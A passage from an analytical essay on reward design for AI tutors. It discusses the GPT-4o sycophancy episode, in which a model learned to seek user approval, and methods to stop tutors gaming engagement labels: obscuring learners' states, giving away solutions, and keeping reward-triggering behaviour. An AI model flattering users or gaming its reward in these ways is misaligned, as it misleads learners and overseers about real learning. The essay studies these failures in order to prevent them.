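The failure of OpenAI's checks is at least as relevant to tutoring. The model did well in the company's standard evaluations and in a small user trial, which measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage. Because the trial measured approval, it couldn't reveal that the model had learned to seek approval. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model because users in the trial had liked it.

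ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a shortage of data wasn't the problem. The ratings also came from the users themselves. Asking learners directly therefore wouldn't protect a tutor from the same mistake, since a learner may sincerely enjoy a turn that taught them nothing.

### Better labels

When raters disagree about a moment, the developer can train on the share of raters who chose each label instead of the majority's choice. Suppose three in ten raters would see confusion in a type of moment. A majority vote of five raters would label such moments confused only 16% of the time, so the labels would lose about half of the confusion that raters saw. Keeping the individual votes preserves the 30% and only requires storing them.

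The evidence for this is encouraging but indirect. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a model on mathematics and used a weak automatic checker to adjust the weights of the model's votes for answers. Only 25–39% of the answers the checker marked correct were right, but training with the adjusted weights beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons. Using the same checker to discard votes made results worse. But soft labels don't help when raters make the same mistake. If half of all raters mistake a compliant learner for an engaged one, the soft label is 0.5 and style B still scores 0.70.

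If raters abstained by marking "?" for the 25 moments in which they had mistaken compliance for engagement, and the developer left these moments out, style B would score 45 out of 75, or 0.60. Style A would again score higher, at 0.62.

But abstention works only if raters are less sure about compliance than about silent thought, and the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose style A asks more questions, and raters mark "?" for 30 of its engaged moments because the learner is silent. Its score falls to 32 out of 70, or 0.46, and style B again scores higher. The developer also has to decide what score to give a doubtful turn in training. If it gets an average score, a tutor that would otherwise score low can raise its score by making learners hard to read.

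**Labelling only the moments that stand out.** When the AutoTutor judges chose which moments to mark, they agreed more with each other and with learners' own reports. By the earlier formula, labels from an unlimited number of judges would correlate with self-report at about 0.33 at these moments, up from 0.22.

The drawback is that most moments are excluded, and those that remain aren't typical. Confusion made up 38% of judgments at the chosen moments, compared with 21% at the fixed stops. Boredom was much less prominent, although its link to poor learning is among the better supported. A reward model trained on these moments would have to extrapolate to quiet learners, who are the ones compliance harms.

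**Relabelling after each round of training.** As the tutor changes, it produces turns that the reward model wasn't trained on. The developer can collect labels for these turns, retrain the reward model and repeat. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four such rounds with a small language model. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the gains faded after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping all the old labels worked better than using only the newest ones or a sample.

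Restarting each round from the original model was also safest. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest version instead, models that had already over-optimised were hard to repair. A developer should therefore keep the original tutor and restart from it rather than try to repair an over-optimised one.

For a tutor, each round requires new lessons with real learners and more of observers' time. Labelling selectively might reduce this work. In one study Gupta and Joshi cite, labelling a fifth of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random. The larger limitation is that Wolf and colleagues took their labels from a model they treated as always right. New labels correct the reward model's errors in predicting raters' judgements, but if the raters mistake compliance for engagement, they will do so in every round.

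### Relying less on the labels

A developer can use labels as a check by training the tutor on something else, such as correct mathematics and not giving away answers, and having observers label a random sample of turns before and after training. Because these labels don't affect the tutor's reward, training doesn't directly encourage it to fool the observers. A sharp fall in engagement, or a sharp rise without any improvement in learning, would be a reason to stop and investigate.

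The drawback is that the labels no longer help the tutor choose between turns. The check also becomes less reliable if the developer uses it to choose the best version. With 400 labelled turns per version, the best of 16 equally good tutors would look about 4 percentage points better than average through luck alone. The check is also useful only if someone acts on a bad result. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns even when user trials look good.

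**Anchoring the reward to later tests.** Test scores are the most direct defence against quiet compliance, because a learner who has only followed instructions should do badly when working alone. But when Macina and colleagues tested the simulated student on the same problem the smallest tutor had taught, rather than a variant, the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution rose from 31% to 47%. The measured learning gain again hardly changed, so the score alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. Their test also came straight after the lesson, so a tutor could do well on it by teaching something the student would forget in a week.

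Delayed tests with real learners are slow and need many of them. A developer would need about 1,600 learners for each version of the tutor to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation. A pre-test that correlates at 0.7 with the final test would roughly halve that number.

A developer could try to save money by rewarding the tutor mostly for engagement and occasionally for test results. Egashira and colleagues tested something similar by replacing their faulty reward with a correct one at regular intervals. When the faulty reward had only stopped the model from improving, using the correct reward in every tenth step was mostly enough. When the faulty reward had made the model worse, one step in ten only slowed the decline, and preventing it took a correct reward in every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the behaviour that triggered the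 faulty reward and learned to combine it with correct answers. A tutor trained this way might keep telling learners what to type while teaching them enough to pass the test.
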